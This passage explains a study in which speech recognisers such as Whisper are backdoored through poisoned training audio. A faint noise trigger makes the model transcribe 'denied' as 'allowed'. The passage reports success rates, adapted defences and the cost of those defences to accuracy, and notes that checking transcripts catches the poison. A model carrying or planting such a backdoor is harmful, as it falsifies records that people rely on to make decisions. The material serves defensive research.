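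A recogniser trained on this data learns to output "allowed" wherever the trigger noise occurs. If someone says "the request was denied" and the attacker adds the trigger over the last word, the transcript reads "the request was allowed". The attacker can change more of a sentence by using several triggers. The trigger is at least 22 dB weaker than the speech, so it has at most about 1/160 of the speech's power.

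Nafez and colleagues tested the method on two sizes of Whisper and two other recognisers, in English and Lithuanian. It succeeded 89.3% of the time on average. They then adapted four defences that others had developed for classifiers. These reduced the success rate to 29.1% but raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. That is too inaccurate for most purposes, so a developer would do better to keep poisoned recordings out of the training data.

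This attack suits cost-conscious attackers, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, better than PGD does, because it requires neither gradients nor knowledge of the model. But the attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the sound that the trained recogniser receives. In the main tests the researchers added the trigger to audio files, though they report that it also works through a loudspeaker.

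The poisoned transcripts also contain a wrong word, which anyone can notice by comparing them with the recordings. A reviewer might mistake it for a slip, but correcting it would still remove the poison. The danger is greatest when nobody checks the transcripts. Developers often adapt models like Whisper to languages with few recordings, and they may have to accept whatever data they can get.
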